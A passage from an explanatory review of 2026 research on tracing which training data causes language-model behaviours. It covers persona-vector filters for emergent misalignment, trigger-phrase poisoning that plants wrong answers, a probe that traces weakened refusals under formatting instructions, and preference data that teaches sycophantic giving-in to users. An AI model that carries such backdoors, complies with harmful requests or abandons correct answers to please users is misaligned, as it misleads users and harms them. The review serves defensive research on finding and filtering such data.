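Here z′ is the training prompt followed by the model's own reply. The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as the gradient methods, but it doesn't account for what the model already does. Suppose that in one example the training reply has an activation of 4 along v and the model's own reply has 3.5, and that in a second example the two activations are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection difference is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second higher, because the model has more to learn from it.

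Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistaken arithmetic. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice but unreliable on arithmetic, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum contains nothing that sounds evil, so a score based only on the training text can detect little.

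The direction, like any probe, can have confounds. In the published examples of opinions, the benign replies begin with a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions, while the harmful ones make confident claims with invented statistics. A direction that detected confidence would therefore identify the harmful replies just as well. Retraining would not expose the mistake, because removing the confident examples would also remove the harmful ones. Finding out whether the direction tracks harm or confidence would require testing it on confident benign replies and hesitant harmful ones.

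The vector filter did best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Training on the full dataset raised Qwen2-7B's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, since that score generally rose with the amount of data.

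Researchers have also searched for the origin of such directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks a million documents by how strongly they activate features linked to misalignment, and tests whether training on the top documents causes misalignment. These documents are a substitute for the models' real training data, which isn't public, so a match does not show where a model learned the feature. Reddy and colleagues summarize the work as finding that the structure of AI-written questions and answers seems important for turning these features into misaligned behavior.

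### The measured quantity decides which examples turn up

Most studies measure a behavior by the loss on a whole reply. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters. They took science questions whose replies contained an answer and an explanation, corrupted some of the examples, and trained Qwen3-8B on the data. In one test, some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that belonged to a different question.

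They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one in the experiment described below. Measures based on the answer's logit found the wrong answers with scores of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the explanation was better at finding the mismatched explanations. With gradient similarity, it scored 0.596, while the answer's lead over its closest competitor scored 0.242.

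In a second test, a trigger phrase made the model give a wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. The training data also included examples that paired the same trigger with the correct answer in other contexts. This is close to a crossed design, because the trigger occurs both with and without the wrong answer.

| Ranking method | Quantity measured on the query | Score for finding poisoned examples |
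|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Logit of the answer | 0.872 |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole reply | 0.481 |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 0.104 |
| Activation similarity | None | 0.492 |
| Random | None | 0.105 |

The loss on the whole reply probably does worse because it averages over every token, so the answer counts for less. Removing the top 10% of examples in the best ranking cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

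Activation similarity scored slightly higher than TracIn with the ordinary loss, but the trigger influenced its ranking. It wrongly selected 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, compared with 10% for random selection. Without those examples in the data, its ranking would have looked better than it was.

Using the right quantity is not enough if the method is weak. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tried three other gradient methods, including LESS, and none scored above 0.23 on the poisoned examples with any quantity they used.

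### Gradient size and fluency as confounds

Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own training examples. For each prompt, it writes a group of replies, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to see whether gradients could be used to identify the replies that produced it. A short round of ordinary training first introduced a pair of nonsense words. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some replies received a large bonus for answering one of the words with the other.

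In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the replies that earned the bonus reduced the behavior in all three runs, while retraining without randomly chosen replies had no effect. The bonus therefore helped cause the behavior, so there was a cause for attribution to find.

Nautiyal compared the usual rankings, based on similarity to the behavior's gradient, with a ranking that used only the size of each gradient. A gradient's size doesn't indicate which behavior it teaches, but the bonus made gradients larger in the steps that contained it. This form of training compares rewards within a group of replies, so a group whose replies all earn the same reward produces no gradient, and the bonus made the rewards differ.

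BehaviorTrace, the set of tests Nautiyal released with the study, first scores whole training steps. It then scores individual replies by AUROC and adds two controls. For the first, a minimal pair, Nautiyal subtracts the gradient of a sentence with a neutral word from the gradient of the same sentence with the planted word. The second removes the effect of fluency, measured as the average log probability of a reply's tokens.

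| What the ranking uses | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: similarity to the behavior | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Steps: gradient size only | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Steps: chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Replies: similarity to the behavior | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Replies: gradient size only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

For steps, the percentages are the precision at the top of the ranking. Ranking steps by gradient size alone did about as well as ranking them by similarity, so a result more than four times chance was little evidence that the method had found the behavior. All the methods had mostly separated steps that produced a gradient from steps that did not.

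Fluency was a confound because the model had learned the behavior so thoroughly that between 82% and 93% of its replies contained the planted word, which made a reply without it improbable. Before the controls, fluency alone reached an AUROC of 0.72 in the third run, compared with 0.67 for similarity. After the controls, neither similarity nor size beat chance in all three runs. A new batch of replies from the same model lowered the second run's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, enough to change the conclusion.

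A target built from the wrong context also failed. When Nautiyal placed the planted word at the start of an artificial reply, the word's gradient had a cosine of −0.11 to 0.00 with its gradient in real replies. A target taken from places where the word actually occurred had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30. A minimal pair therefore has to resemble the text in which the behavior appears.

The planted behavior is a single nonsense word in one small model, so similarity might do better on a behavior that affects a whole reply. But gradient size and fluency take little compute to measure, and if a targeted method can't outperform them, its results don't show that it found the behavior.

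### A formatting instruction that weakened refusals

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a behavior that nobody had deliberately introduced. After its first round of training on example replies, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After the next round, it still refused those requests on their own, but often complied when they came with a harmless instruction about length or format.

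The second round used preference data, in which each prompt has an accepted reply and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the later model complied, and only with the instruction present. For each prompt, they ran the earlier model on both models' replies and subtracted its average activation on its own refusal from its average activation on the later model's reply. They averaged the 150 differences to get their probe.

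They computed the same kind of difference, accepted minus rejected, for every training pair and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe. Because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, the subtraction should remove much of the prompt's topic even before averaging.

| Change to the preference data before retraining | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
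| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair that includes a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

The researchers measured the fall on 120 real user prompts not used to build the probe. At 30,000 pairs, the probe outperformed both a language model that rated harmfulness and an adapted version of LESS, although both did better than the probe at the smallest number tested. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the rating model and $320 for LESS.

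The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 63%. Twenty models wrote the replies, and if all were equally common, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs instead of 8%. The researchers chose the most effective four using a variant that compared each pair with all 150 differences separately and kept the highest similarity. This favors pairs that strongly match one instance over pairs that weakly match them all, as a power mean with a very large exponent would.

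It is less clear whether the probe represents the effect of formatting instructions or just compliance. In its top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused, so a probe that detected only compliance would also rank them highly. Many of these pairs also contained detailed instructions about tone and format. Adding the probe's direction to the earlier model's activations made that model comply only when a formatting instruction was present, which suggests that the probe represents something more specific than compliance. But when the rating model also considered how well a reply followed instructions, its ranking worked no better. A direct test would be to remove compliant pairs with formatting instructions from one copy of the data, and an equal number of compliant pairs without them from another.

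### When filtering works no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried a similar approach on seven behaviors of OLMo 3 7B, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They trained the model on about 25,000 example replies, a 1% sample of the full dataset. They then ranked the examples with a probe, activation differences, a language model judge, and EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC.

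Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest generally reduced a behavior no more than removing random examples did. Refusal was the clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold just as often.

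They tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed half of the mixture.

| Ranking method | Financial answers among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
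| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods can therefore work, but this test was much easier because the harmful answers all came from one source and were about finance, so a method that detected the topic would have succeeded. EK-FAC removed more financial answers than activation differences did, yet left twice as much misalignment, so counting how many of the right examples a method removes is a poor substitute for retraining the model.

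### What might explain the difference

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of the behaviors, and that training mainly taught it to act as an assistant. The model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 14.5% of the time before this training and 49% afterward. Acting as an assistant therefore accompanied every behavior they measured. An increase in presenting both sides could mean only that the model had begun to answer questions, which any example of an assistant's reply could teach.

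Two further experiments support this explanation. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviors still appeared, although refusal did not. They also cut off replies just before a behavior began and had the model from before this training continue them. This earlier model did much the same as the fully trained one for most behaviors except refusal and validating feelings, so the training seems to have taught those two. But filtering failed to remove validating feelings, so it can't always remove a behavior that the model learned in this round of training.

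A behavior may also come from small differences spread across most of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied Goodfire's method to preference data for OLMo 3 to trace the model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. This tendency had risen from 12% to 32% during preference training. Removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. Only 11 pairs in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly.

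In half of the data, a large Qwen model had written all the accepted replies and a small one all the rejected replies. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on this type of data gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The accepted and rejected replies also differed in quality and in every other habit of the two models, so the large model's tendency to give in was confounded with quality in every pair. Removing some pairs leaves that confound in the rest, but using different models to write the replies can change it. Across 15 combinations of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

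The type of training probably doesn't explain why Goodfire succeeded, since Blank and colleagues also used preference data and a similar probe. Rosser and Lee's small sample and limited form of fine-tuning may have weakened their results, but they removed refusal under the same conditions. The OLMo 2 behavior also involved refusing or complying, and in many of the flagged pairs one reply refused and the other complied. Filtering seems to work best when a limited set of examples demonstrates the behavior and the rest of the data doesn't also teach it.

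Researchers could test the second condition before ranking any examples, by training a model on an unrelated part of the data, such as the coding problems. If the behavior appears anyway, removing the examples that look most responsible is unlikely to prevent it.
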